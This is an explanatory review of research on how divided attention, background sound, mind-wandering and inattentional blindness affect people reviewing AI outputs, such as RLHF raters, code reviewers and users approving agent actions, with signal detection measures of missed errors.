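# Human attention and error detection when reviewing AI outputs while multitasking

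## What reviewers do and how missed errors are measured

*Reviewers* are people who inspect text, code or actions that an AI system has produced or proposes. Some are *raters*, who score or rank a model's answers during training, and developers use those judgments to adjust the model. Others are *overseers*, who accept, correct or stop a system's work once it is in use. For example, a programmer might read AI-written code before it goes into a product, or an office worker might decide whether a software agent may delete a folder.

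Reviewing an AI's output does little good if the reviewer misses the errors, and many people review while doing something else. Psychologists have studied divided attention, meaning attention to two or more tasks during the same period, extensively, but most of this research uses tasks much simpler than reading an AI answer. To judge how far it applies, we need to know what reviewers have to do and measure missed errors in a way that separates failing to see an error from seeing something odd and letting it pass.

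### Three review jobs

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model towards outputs people prefer, human raters read a prompt and two chatbot answers and mark the better one. Companies use these choices to train a reward model, which learns to imitate the raters and then, as *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, judges many more outputs than people could. Outside firms often supply the raters. For example, Scale AI and Translated hired and managed those for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of such comparisons. The work can also include grading outputs against a broad range of criteria and trying to provoke unsafe ones, according to a statement by the AI company Anthropic quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025). If a rater overlooks a false claim in the smoother of two answers and marks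 that answer as better, the training data will contain a preference for an answer with an error.

Reviewing AI-written code takes longer and involves more steps. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large technology company. These developers rarely watched an agent while it ran. They reviewed its work afterwards, typically by going through the diff (the lines the agent added and removed) file by file. When they asked for a correction, they felt they had to read everything again because the agent might have changed other parts of the code too. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 developers at work and found the same separation between running an agent and reviewing its work. One participant counted how many tests passed, then tried the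 feature by hand.

A user can approve an agent's action in a second or two. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally prompted users to approve or refuse each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that follows, when people stop looking closely at what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Anthropic published those figures to explain why, from August 2026, an automatic classifier would handle most of the prompts on several subscription plans. The company still advises people to review actions themselves when production infrastructure is at stake.

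### The steps of a review

Suppose a shop refunds orders up to and including thirty days old, and an agent writes a function that refunds orders *less than* thirty days old. To catch the error, the reviewer has to look at the right line and understand that an order placed exactly thirty days ago gets no refund. She has to compare that with a standard, here the shop's policy, which may be in a document or only in her head. Then she has to decide whether to flag it, and remember what she checked and objected to so that she can tell whether the next version fixes it. If no test covers day thirty, only the reviewer can catch the error before it affects customers. An error that no failed test or visible symptom reveals is called a *silent defect*.

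Reviewers look, understand, compare, decide and remember, but the difficulty of each step varies greatly by job. A permission prompt may be one line long, so reading it takes almost no effort and the hard part is understanding what the command would do. A rater comparing answers has two texts to understand. In code review, the standard to compare against can be hard to pin down. One developer observed by Park and colleagues said that a plan never captures all of his intent, and that the agent's guesses become visible only at review. Code is also harder to understand when someone else wrote it; a developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that his grasp of agent-written code was "very surface level". Distraction could therefore interfere at five points or more, and there is no reason to expect it to do the same harm at each.

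### Four ways to divide attention

A *simultaneous second task* is one the reviewer does during the review. For example, a rater listens to a podcast while reading two answers, or a developer follows a meeting while scrolling through a diff. The *dual-task cost* is the loss in speed or accuracy on one task because of the other.

In *task switching*, the reviewer alternates between tasks, working on one at a time. Lascau, Gould and colleagues (2019), in *Monotasking or multitasking*, give the example of an online worker who leaves a job half done to check the queue for better ones. They exclude looking up a fact that the job requires, because that serves the same goal. A rater who opens another tab to verify a date is therefore doing the job well, not switching tasks. Developers who run several agents switch between outputs as part of their work.

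An *interruption*, such as a phone call, a child or an alert, also causes a switch, but the reviewer doesn't choose when it happens. Online workers often install the tools that send them alerts. In a survey in the *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021), 85.4% of respondents used at least one tool for finding and catching well-paid jobs, and the researchers warn that such tools may interrupt whatever their users are doing. Williams, Mark and colleagues (2019) found much the same in interviews with 21 full-time workers.

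*Mind-wandering* can happen without a second task. Albert and Smilek (2023), in *Comparing attentional disengagement between Prolific and MTurk samples*, defined it for their participants as "having thoughts unrelated to the task". A rater's eyes may be moving down the page while she plans dinner. A log of windows and clicks would not reveal this, so researchers have to stop people at intervals and ask whether their minds have wandered.

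### How often online raters multitask

Nearly all the figures come from people doing online work other than reviewing AI outputs, mostly on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid jobs. Researchers either ask people or log their browser activity, and each method has an obvious weakness.

*The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) reports that, among workers with good approval records whom Chandler and colleagues asked, 27% admitted to having been with other people during the study, 18% to watching television, 14% to listening to music and 6% to chatting online. Drody, Pereira and Smilek (2023) did a larger self-report analysis in *A desire for distraction*, pooling 16 online studies from their own laboratory with 2,972 participants. Most participants had answered a yes-or-no question about whether they did anything else during the task. The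 pooled rate of reported multitasking was 38%, with a 95% confidence interval from 25% to 50%, but individual studies ranged from 9% to 85%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular one. The five MTurk studies averaged 25% and the student samples 44%, but the difference was not statistically significant. A "yes" could also mean anything from one glance at a phone to listening to music throughout.

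Logging does not rely on participants to report their multitasking honestly. Gould, Cox and Brumby (2013) recorded each time the window of an online data-entry experiment lost focus. They had told their 22 participants, recruited from a university pool, that it was essential to stay and that leaving could cost them pay. Thirteen still left at least once during trials that took 32 minutes on average. The median number of departures was six and the highest was 86, with an average absence of 16 seconds. *Diminished control in crowdsourcing* (2016), by the same three researchers, reports that crowdworkers switched once every five minutes on average, with indications that more frequent switching went with worse performance. It also reports that a message encouraging people to stay focused, shown only after a detected switch, reduced the switching.

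Lascau and colleagues combined both methods in a questionnaire for MTurk workers who had each completed at least 10,000 jobs. Of the 303 whose answers they analysed, 217 complained of getting distracted. The logs showed a mean of 7.53 tab switches per person, with a mean length of about 28 seconds and a maximum of eleven and a half minutes. None of these logs records off-screen distractions, such as a television, or what the person did while away.

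Recruitment also makes a large difference. Albert and Smilek gave the same memory-based attention task to people on MTurk and on Prolific, a rival platform. The odds of admitting to media use during the study were about 20 times higher on MTurk. After the researchers raised the pay and required a longer work record on MTurk, the odds were still about five times higher. MTurk is closing, and Amazon gave its customers until the end of October 2026 to settle completed work, according to *Connect*, a page from CloudResearch, which sells a replacement.

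This evidence makes it likely that people who rate AI answers also multitask, since many do similar work under similar conditions, but it gives no usable estimate of how much. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) acknowledges that direct evidence from preference ranking remains limited. Vendors' raters may be more closely supervised than the MTurk workers were, or work longer hours. Nobody appears to have logged their attention and published the results.

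### Telling a missed error from an unflagged one

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick faint signals out of noise, offers the standard way to score a reviewer. Treat an error as the signal. A flawed output that the reviewer flags is a *hit*, and one that she accepts is a *miss*. A sound output that she flags is a *false alarm*. The hit rate is the share of flawed outputs flagged, the false-alarm rate the share of sound ones flagged, and from these two rates come two further numbers:

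d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a distance on the bell curve, in standard deviations: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28. In the basic model, every output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. This impression is stronger on average for flawed outputs than for sound ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap considerably and are assumed to have the same spread. *Sensitivity*, d', is the distance between the two averages. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that when d' is zero, the reviewer cannot tell flawed outputs from sound ones. The *criterion*, c, is how strong an impression must be for the reviewer to flag the output, measured from midway between the averages. A reviewer with a higher c requires more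 evidence before flagging.

In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Carla each review the same batch of 100 outputs, 20 of which are flawed. Ana gives the review her full attention, while Ben and Carla each do something else at the same time.

| Reviewer | Hits (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, focused | 16 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 | 88 |
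| Ben, distracted | 12 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.90 | 0.70 | 88 |
| Carla, distracted | 12 | 16 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.29 | 76 |

Ben and Carla each miss eight errors, but distraction affected them differently, which their hit rates alone don't show. Ben still distinguishes flawed from sound outputs almost as well as Ana does. The main change is that he wants more evidence before he objects. This shift in his criterion alone, with his sensitivity still at Ana's level, would have lowered his hit rate to about 0.64. Carla's criterion is close to Ana's, but her sensitivity is lower by nearly half.

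Ben and Carla therefore need different remedies. If Ben were persuaded to flag outputs on weaker suspicion, so that his criterion returned to 0.22, he would catch about 77% of the errors and raise about 10 false alarms. Carla would have to flag about 29 of the 80 sound outputs to catch as many errors this way, so she needs fewer distractions or more time instead.

Overall accuracy is no substitute, since Ana and Ben both get 88 decisions right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that when a language model audits another system's recommendations, its accuracy can change because it detects the difference better or because it flags problems more readily. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows a similar problem in people. Its 290 participants judged whether a set of words contained a given theme, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor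 d' differed significantly between the groups, but participants who received an AI recommendation required less evidence to declare a theme present, with c 0.19 to 0.34 lower than among people working alone.

Real review data often lack a false-alarm rate. Anthropic had a research vendor insert one plainly dangerous command into the permission prompts of 1,053 paid testers, and 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. That is a very low hit rate, but Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the same testers. Those who did not refuse the command may have been unable to recognise the danger, unwilling to stop the work over a doubt, or may not have read the prompt.

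Signal detection measures don't distinguish between errors a reviewer read and missed and errors in outputs he never opened. If a reviewer with Ana's abilities opens only three-quarters of the outputs and accepts the rest unseen, his hit rate falls to 0.60 and his false-alarm rate to 0.075, which gives a d' of 1.69 and a c of 0.59. These scores resemble those of Ben, a somewhat less sensitive reviewer who needs strong evidence before flagging an error, even though this reviewer judged every output he opened exactly as Ana would. Only a record of what he looked at would show the difference. Comparing two answers requires a different analysis because the rater must choose one and cannot accept both. Bias in that task appears as a tendency to choose, say, whichever answer comes first.

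All of these measures require somebody to know which outputs are flawed, which usually means planting *seeded errors*. Planting too few makes the measured hit rate imprecise. With 20 flawed outputs, a measured hit rate of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.11, so one batch could not reliably separate Ben from Ana. A perfect score is also a problem, because z(1) is infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a common correction, replacing a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n and a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of trials. A reviewer who caught all 20 errors would then have a hit rate of 0.975 in the formula.

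## How a second task interferes with checking text

A second task can slow reviewers down, reduce their understanding of the text, or make them miss errors they would otherwise have caught. Each of these effects may occur without the others. Psychologists have three main explanations for this interference, which lead to different predictions about which second tasks should be most harmful.

### Three accounts of dual-task cost

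According to the *central bottleneck* account, people can perceive several things at once but can make only one decision at a time. Harold Pashler made the case for this account in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (1994), using experiments with pairs of very short tasks. A participant might hear a tone and say whether it was high or low, then see a letter and press the matching key. When the letter appears soon after the tone, people take longer to press the key. Pashler argued that they can see the letter while they are still dealing with the tone, but cannot choose a key until they have chosen what to say.

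Let P, D and R be the times needed to perceive, decide and respond, with 1 for the tone and 2 for the letter, and let G be the gap between them. The time from the letter to the keypress is then

RT₂ = max(P₁ + D₁, G + P₂) + D₂ + R₂ − G

The "max" is there because the decision about the letter can't start until the participant has both decided about the tone and perceived the letter. Suppose perceiving takes 100 milliseconds, deciding 200 and responding 100. With a gap of 400 milliseconds between the tone and the letter, the keypress comes 400 milliseconds after the letter, as if there had been no tone. With a gap of 50 milliseconds, it comes 550 milliseconds after the letter. If the letter is blurred so that perceiving it takes 50 milliseconds longer, the keypress comes 50 milliseconds later at the long gap but no later at the short gap, because the participant was still deciding about the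 tone. Experimenters have found this pattern, which is good evidence that the queue forms at the decision rather than at perception.

A text stays on the screen, so a reviewer can delay her decision about it. The bottleneck account therefore predicts that a second task will slow her down but make her miss few errors, provided she goes back and finishes each judgement. She will miss more if a deadline or a queue of jobs makes her move on before she has decided.

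In *Attention and Effort* (1973), Daniel Kahneman proposes a *shared capacity* account, in which people have a single limited supply of mental effort that they can split between tasks in any proportion. The supply rises somewhat with arousal, and performance suffers when the tasks together demand more than the supply. On this view, interference depends mainly on how hard the second task and the review are, and hardly at all on the kind of second task. A distracted reviewer should therefore still catch easy errors but miss difficult ones.

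Christopher Wickens instead proposed that people have *multiple resources*, which differ by sense (sight or hearing), by code (verbal or spatial) and by stage (perceiving and thinking, or responding). In his model, tasks interfere to the extent that they use the same resources. A rater who listens to a podcast while reading an answer uses different senses for the two tasks, which reduces interference, but both tasks require language. The model therefore predicts that the podcast will interfere with her reading more than an equally demanding task without words, such as fitting shapes together.

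Verbal and visual tasks cannot draw on wholly separate supplies of attention, however. *Domain-Specific Control of Selective Attention* describes an experiment by de Fockert and colleagues in which people held digits in memory while classifying printed names as pop stars or politicians and ignoring the face shown with each name. When the digits were harder to hold, the parts of the brain that process faces responded more strongly to the irrelevant face. The verbal load had weakened people's control over a visual distraction, as Kahneman would expect but a strict version of Wickens's model would not. Both accounts can be partly right, since any demanding second task may impair performance, and may impair it more when both tasks need words.

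### Why errors of meaning are hard to catch

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this *Moses illusion* in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might be distorted and unanswerable. Even so, according to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, participants answered 52.3% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong when they knew enough to object. In a further study, the researchers put the wrong name at the start of a statement, "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked whether it was true. The rate fell to 26.5%. Putting the name first probably helped, but the change from question to statement may have helped too. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, compared questions with statements and found more illusions with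 questions.

Readers often miss the error when Moses replaces Noah in a question about the ark, because both are Old Testament figures whose stories involve water. A reader who checks only for a rough match will find one. The psycholinguist Fernanda Ferreira and her colleagues argue that much ordinary reading works this way. Readers build an interpretation that is *good enough* for their purpose and often leave the details unchecked. In one of Ferreira's experiments, people who heard sentences such as "The dog was bitten by the man" sometimes reported that the dog had done the biting, because they relied on what usually happens between dogs and men instead of on the grammar.

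A word that nearly fits may also take longer to judge than one that plainly doesn't. Khanzhyn, van Heuven and Rataj (2023), in *The impact of spatial and verbal working memory load on semantic relatedness*, asked people whether pairs of Polish words were related in meaning. People responded fastest to closely related pairs ("hip" and "knee"), more slowly to unrelated pairs ("office" and "knee"), and slowest to loosely related pairs ("muscle" and "knee"). If the same holds for whole sentences, a reviewer who rushes will miss errors that are nearly right before she misses obvious ones.

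A reviewer can spot a typing slip from the word itself. If an agent writes "refnud" in a comment, she doesn't need to know the shop's policy to see the mistake. But in the function that refunds orders *less than* thirty days old, every word is spelled correctly. To find the fault, she has to combine several words, recall the policy and compare the two. These steps take *working memory*, the limited store in which people hold and use information for a few seconds.

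In *Working-Memory and Error-Detection in Texts*, Larigauderie and colleagues (1998) had people search texts for errors with or without a second task. The second task was either repeating the same sounds aloud, which occupies the inner voice but needs little thought, or random generation, in which people keep producing items in an unpredictable order and must make one small decision after another. According to Büttner's summary of the results, people who repeated sounds caught fewer errors of meaning and grammar that spanned several words than people without a second task, but just as many errors within single words. Random generation interfered more. People took longer yet caught fewer errors of meaning and grammar, and they also missed more of the spelling errors that a reader can only recognise by knowing the correct form. They caught as many typing slips as they did without a second task.

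That pattern fits a mixture of the accounts better than any one of them. Occupying the voice alone made readers worse at detecting errors that require keeping several words in mind at once, as Wickens would predict. Making a stream of decisions impaired detection more, and across a wider range of errors, as Kahneman and Pashler would predict. A reviewer who does something else while reading may therefore still catch typing slips at her usual rate and mistake this for a sign that she is reading carefully.

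### Adding a load to the Moses illusion

Büttner ran two experiments in which participants judged general-knowledge statements true or false while doing a second task. Some statements contained a wrong word that nearly fitted, as in the Moses illusion. Participants then took a multiple-choice test so that Büttner could distinguish errors they had missed from facts they did not know. The table gives her results.

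| Experiment | Second task | Flawed statements judged true | Flawed statements correctly rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (48 people analysed) | None | 39.3% | 50.7% | 3.7 s per response |
| 1 | Repeating "the" | 41.3% | 38.8% | 4.7 s per response |
| 1 | Adding two-digit numbers | 36.5% | 42.2% | 9.5 s per response |
| 2 (47 people analysed) | None | 24.1% | 64.1% | 379 s in total |
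| 2 | Repeating "1, 2, 3, 4" | 31.6% | 57.5% | 279 s in total |
| 2 | Saying random digits | 35.0% | 52.7% | 285 s in total |

In the first experiment, the second task made no significant difference to the illusion. Büttner suspected that the task had been poorly controlled, since nobody recorded whether people kept repeating "the" and the software couldn't check their sums. In the second experiment, she had the two groups with a second task speak their digits in time with a metronome, and a microphone recorded when they spoke. The control group heard the same clicks but was told to ignore them. The illusion was more common in the groups with a second task, but after correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the random-digit group and the control group was significant.

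The time people took may explain part of the contrast. People who added numbers took more than twice as long as those with no second task but did not accept more flawed statements. Büttner thought it likely that they were switching between the sums and the sentences. In the second experiment, people who spoke digits finished about a quarter sooner than the control group and accepted more flawed statements. They may have hurried to finish an unpleasant combination of tasks, in which case haste, rather than a shortage of working memory, caused some of their extra errors. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but a reviewer who slows down under load may at least lose time instead of making more errors.

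A higher illusion rate could also mean that people had become more willing to answer "true". In an earlier online experiment by Büttner, 138 volunteers judged the same 12 flawed statements, mixed with mostly true statements for some volunteers and mostly false ones for others. People fell for 26.6% of the flawed statements in the mostly true list and 18.3% in the mostly false list. They also judged fewer true statements correctly in the mostly false list (52.4%, against 74.8% in the mostly true list), so much of the difference came from a shift in their criterion for answering "true".

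Mata, Ferreira and Reis (2013), in *A process-dissociation analysis of semantic illusions*, tried to find out which part of the judgement a load disrupts. They distinguished checking a sentence against memory from the automatic impression of truth that arises when its words go together. The usual equations for separating two such processes are simple. Let C be the probability that checking settles the matter, and A the probability that a sentence feels true when checking has not:

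probability of accepting a sound sentence = C + (1 − C)A

probability of accepting a flawed sentence = (1 − C)A

In an invented example, C is 0.5 and A is 0.8, so a person accepts 90% of sound sentences and 40% of flawed ones. A second task then reduces C to 0.3 and leaves A unchanged, so she accepts 86% of sound sentences and 56% of flawed ones. On the measures used for Ana, Ben and Carla, her sensitivity drops from 1.53 to 0.93 while her criterion rises only slightly, from 0.51 to 0.62, so her loss is like Carla's rather than Ben's.

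Mata and colleagues found that cognitive load increased semantic illusions by weakening controlled checking, while the automatic impression was unaffected. Their equations assume that the two processes work independently, which is open to dispute. If the finding is right, though, distraction weakens checking without making a fluent, well-connected answer sound any less convincing.

### Phishing emails under memory load

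Judging an email resembles reviewing an AI answer more closely than judging a sentence about the Ark does, because the text is longer, the clues are scattered and some of the messages are genuine. *Phishing detection in multitasking contexts* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026; published online September 2025) reports two online experiments in which people judged emails while under a memory load. Nearly 1,000 people took part, according to *Multitasking Raises Risk of Phishing, UAlbany Study Finds* (Parker, 2025). Participants had to remember eight digits under the heavier load and two under the lighter one, according to a second-hand summary, *Beware Phishing Scams* (LeadingAge Ohio, 2025).

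People under the heavier load judged the emails less accurately, but the size of the drop is less clear. Parker, writing for the lead author's university, says accuracy plummeted. *Under Pressure, Even Trained Users Miss the Signs of Phishing* (2025), a blog post edited with generative AI, gives a regression coefficient of −0.124 (p = 0.049) for the first experiment. If those figures are correct and the coefficient is standardised, the effect was small and only just reached the conventional threshold for significance, so "plummeted" would overstate it. A fall in accuracy alone also doesn't show whether people lost sensitivity or shifted their criterion.

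Lu and colleagues start from the theory that people must keep a goal active in memory to act on it. Someone answering email while remembering eight digits may therefore never think to ask whether a message is genuine. A short reminder about phishing improved detection and reduced the harm done by the memory load. This would be surprising if the digits had simply left too little capacity for checking, since a reminder adds no capacity.

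Reminders mattered more for emails that promised a gain than for emails that threatened a loss. The authors' universities give opposite explanations. Parker writes that threats put people on their guard even without a prompt, whereas Binghamton University quotes a statement that threatening messages are the hardest to detect no matter what one does. The two explanations would call for different remedies, and the published abstract doesn't indicate which is right.

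Forgetting the goal is probably a greater risk in some review jobs than in others. A rater comparing two answers has the question "which is better?" in front of her throughout. A programmer who gets a permission prompt wants to finish the feature, and checking the command is secondary. He is like the person reading email, and a well-timed reminder might help him more than it would help the rater.

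### Reading and proofreading with background sound

Many reviewers have something playing in the room rather than a second task in the strict sense. *Auditory Distraction During Reading* (Vasilev, Kirkby and Angele, 2018) pooled 65 studies of noise, speech and music, and found that all three had a small but reliably harmful effect on reading. Intelligible speech and music with lyrics disturbed readers most, which supports the view that hearing language interferes with reading it. That view cannot explain why plain noise also did some harm.

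Experiments that change only the language of the sound give clearer evidence. In *Reading is disrupted by intelligible background speech*, Vasilev, Liversedge and colleagues (2019) tracked the eye movements of English readers while they heard English speech, Mandarin speech, noise or nothing. Speech they could understand had little effect on their first reading of the words but made them reread more. *Impact of background music on reading comprehension* reports that Chinese college students understood less of a text when the lyrics were in the same language as the text than when they were in another language.

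*Distracted While Reading?* describes one explanation, in which sound distracts readers in two ways. Some sound triggers the same kind of processing as reading, so a reader who hears speech cannot help following it while she works out the meaning of the text. Other sound pulls her attention away from the page. Rettie, Marsh and colleagues (2024), in *Auditory distraction during reading*, cite research suggesting that an unexpected sound disrupts the planning of the next eye movement. A steady hum and a pinging phone may therefore differ greatly in how much they distract a reader, even at the same volume.

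*Distracted While Reading?* cites three studies in which background speech harmed proofreading, the task closest to review. In the paper's own experiment, which tested memory for text, a harder-to-read font shielded people from the effects of noise and speech. If capacity were fixed, harder reading should have left people less able to cope with the sound. Kahneman's version of capacity theory can explain the result, because people may put more effort into a harder task. The experiment did not measure errors caught, so it does not show that a harder-to-read font would help people check AI answers.

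Participants in most of these studies try to ignore the sound, whereas a rater with a podcast on wants to follow it, so her loss is likely to be larger than the small average that Vasilev, Kirkby and Angele found. A newer meta-analysis, Shen's *Distractions in digital reading* (2025), is consistent with this. It combined 32 studies whose distractions included messaging, television and reading other material as well as music and noise. The pooled effect on comprehension was −0.64 standard deviations, which would put the average distracted reader below about 74% of undistracted ones. The figure deserves some caution because the paper describes its literature search twice, once with five English-language databases and once with three, and because it combines distractions as different as messaging and music.

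Comprehension scores are also a poor guide to how many errors a reader would catch, because a reader can correctly answer questions about a text's meaning after missing a false date in it. Someone who rereads a passage may keep her comprehension intact and lose only time. Büttner cites work in which people found more errors of grammar and meaning on successive readings. An employer who measures only speed might therefore penalise a distracted reviewer who rereads to compensate and reward one who does not.

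### Can practice or light music remove the cost?

Some people learn to combine demanding tasks with practice. In *Skills of Divided Attention* (1976), Spelke, Hirst and Neisser trained two students to read stories while writing down dictated words. At first the students read slowly and understood less. After about six weeks of regular practice, they read as fast and understood as much as they did without the dictation. With further training, they could write down each word's category instead of the word itself. Although both tasks used language, neither that overlap nor a fixed supply of effort permanently prevented the students from combining them.

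This result is evidence against the claim that divided attention must always harm reading. It is weaker evidence that a rater can check text well while listening to a podcast. The students practised one combination of tasks for months, under supervision, and the researchers tested comprehension, not the detection of planted errors. The text a reviewer checks changes from one output to the next, and what she listens to changes too. Practice helps most when a task becomes routine, but the most important errors in review are unfamiliar ones that routine doesn't prepare her to catch.

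Being used to studying with music seems to protect against its interference only partly, at best. *Impact of background music on reading comprehension* reports that, with music on, the Chinese students who usually listened to music while studying understood more than those who usually did not. But even the habitual listeners had their lowest average scores with Mandarin songs. The habit itself may not have helped them, because the people least disturbed by music may be the ones who choose to study with it.

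In Kahneman's model, attentional capacity rises with arousal, so light music might leave a bored rater with more attention for the work, even though listening uses some of it. *The effects of background music on neural responses during reading comprehension* tested whether music raises arousal during reading. Neither high-arousal nor low-arousal music did, and both changed participants' brain responses to the text. The paper does acknowledge that music played *before* a task can improve performance by lifting people's mood.

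Music that doesn't impair reading is easier to find than music that improves it. *Emotionally congruent music and text increase immersion and appraisal* reviews studies in which loud, fast music reduced comprehension but soft, slow music did not, and in which people read worse than in silence only when the music was not what they would have chosen for studying. A reviewer who wants music would do best with something quiet, familiar and without words. These results come from reading tests, though, and someone checking her two-hundredth answer of the day may be in a different state. If music keeps her from daydreaming or giving up, it could be worth a small loss of comprehension. To find out, researchers would have to plant errors late in a long session and compare how many reviewers catch with and without music.

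### Predicting one's own losses

Reviewers who could tell how much a second task impairs their checking could decide sensibly when to take one on. Finley, Benjamin and McCarley (2014), in *Metacognition of Multitasking*, tested whether people can judge the effect of a second task. Participants practised keeping a cursor on a target that moved erratically around a circular track. Separately, they practised a listening task in which they compared each new item with one they had heard a few items earlier. The researchers showed them how well they had tracked the target on its own and asked them to predict how well they would track it while listening. Participants then did both tasks together.

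Most people correctly expected their performance to drop, and a majority overestimated the drop. But the predicted and actual drops were almost uncorrelated across people, so those who expected to cope well coped no better, on the whole, than those who expected to do badly.

Some of that may be noise, because the drop in performance is a difference between two scores, each measured with error, and this weakens any correlation with it. Even so, the result undercuts the common defence that multitasking may harm others but "doesn't affect me". A rater who says this may be right, but her saying so is poor evidence. She also gets less feedback than Finley's participants, who could see the cursor slide off the target, because nothing on the screen changes when a reviewer misses a silent defect.

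## Covert attention and inattentional blindness

A record of where a reviewer looked would show which outputs they never opened, but much less about how well they took in the others. People can attend to something without looking at it, and they can fail to notice something they are looking straight at. Reviewers can also notice an error and not mention it. This leaves the error unflagged, just as failing to notice it does, but the two failures have different causes and call for different remedies.

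### Attention can move while the eyes stay still

Michael Posner showed in *Orienting of Attention* (1980) that people can shift their attention without moving their eyes. In his cueing experiment, a participant keeps her eyes on the middle of a screen. An arrow appears there, pointing left or right. After a short delay, a light comes on at one side, and she presses a key as soon as she detects it. The light comes on at the side the arrow points to about 80% of the time, so she benefits from attending to that side. On some trials a plus sign appears instead, which doesn't indicate a side.

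People respond fastest when the light comes on where the arrow pointed, more slowly after a plus sign, and slowest when the light comes on at the opposite side. The differences are a few hundredths of a second. Participants press the same key whichever side the light is on, so the arrow can't help them prepare a left or right response. The experimenters also monitor participants' eyes and discard trials on which they moved, so eye movements can't explain the faster responses. Psychologists call this shift of attention without eye movement *covert* attention. The slow responses after a misleading arrow show that attending to one side makes people slower to detect a light on the other, even when they have nothing else to do.

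Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, note that covert attention can shift faster and more often than the eyes, which make about four voluntary movements a second. A radiologist's attention may therefore reach a suspicious spot before her eyes do. Covert attention helps less with reading, because people see fine detail only near the point they are looking at, and farther out, neighbouring letters make each other hard to recognise. Suppose a developer's eyes rest on line 40 of a diff while he watches for a reply in a chat window at the edge of the screen. He can't read the reply without looking at it, but watching for it takes some of his attention away from line 40, even though an eye tracker would record that he looked at that line.

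Asking a reviewer what she looked at would not help much either. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. A reviewer who says she looked at every paragraph may therefore be reporting what she thinks a sensible reviewer would do rather than what she did.

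### Eyes that move over unread text

Posner's participants attended to a place on the screen that they weren't looking at. In *mindless reading*, the reader's eyes keep moving across the page while she attends to her own thoughts. Research cited by Mézière, Hautala and colleagues (2025) in *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* suggests that this happens during 20–40% of reading time. They describe a cascade in which the reader first becomes less sensitive to properties of the words, such as how common they are, then processes the sentences less fully, and finally understands the text less well.

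On average, mindless reading seems to do only modest harm to comprehension. *Demotivated, but still attentive* cites a meta-analysis by Bonifacci and colleagues that found a correlation of −0.21 between the two. The paper calls this substantial, but it accounts for only about 4% of the variation in comprehension. The average may hide an important difference between readers who notice that their minds have wandered and those who don't. In a study described in *Mind wandering in reading*, only those who didn't notice understood less. Readers in that study saw one word at a time and couldn't go back. In ordinary reading, people reread almost half the time after their minds have wandered, according to *What breaks the flow of reading?*. But a reviewer who doesn't notice that her mind has wandered has no reason to reread.

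Some researchers have tested for mindless reading by inserting gibberish or errors into a text. Smallwood, Fishman and Schooler's *Counting the Cost of an Absent Mind* (2007) describes readers who carried on for many words after a passage had turned into gibberish. In *Motivating meta-awareness of mind wandering*, Zedelius, Broadway and Schooler (2015) treated a reader's failure to notice gibberish as a sign of mind wandering. In *Your mind wanders weakly, your mind wanders deeply* (2012), Schad, Nuthmann and Engbert planted errors that took different levels of understanding to detect. Under conditions likely to make minds wander, readers missed more of the errors that required deeper understanding. Larigauderie and colleagues similarly found that a second task impaired the detection of errors of meaning but not of typing slips. A wandering mind may therefore harm a review in some of the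 same ways as a second task, even when the reviewer is doing nothing else.

Eye tracking might detect mind-wandering well enough to compare two ways of arranging raters' work, but not well enough to accuse a particular rater of failing to read a particular answer. Mézière and colleagues report that mind-wandering tends to go with more blinking, more skipped words and longer average fixations (the pauses between eye movements). Studies disagree about how the time spent on individual words changes. Programs trained on such measures have identified mind-wandering with 59–74% accuracy, so even the best was wrong about a quarter of the time.

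### What counts as inattentional blindness

*Inattentional blindness* is the failure to notice a fully visible, unexpected thing while attending to something else. In the best-known experiment on it, Simons and Chabris's *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), people watched a video of two teams passing basketballs and counted the passes made by the team in white shirts. A woman in a gorilla suit walked through the players and stayed in view for about five seconds. About half of the viewers did not notice her.

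People often use "inattentional blindness" for any failure to notice something obvious. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, set three conditions for a proper test. The object must be completely unexpected. The participant must be able to do the main task without detecting it. The researchers must measure noticing directly, by asking whether the person saw the object or by recording an action that leaves no doubt; a glance at the object isn't enough.

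The first condition is hard to meet more than once with the same person. After the experimenter has asked about a gorilla, viewers reserve some attention for spotting one. Any later miss reflects how well they divide their attention between counting and watching for surprises. Each participant therefore provides a single trial.

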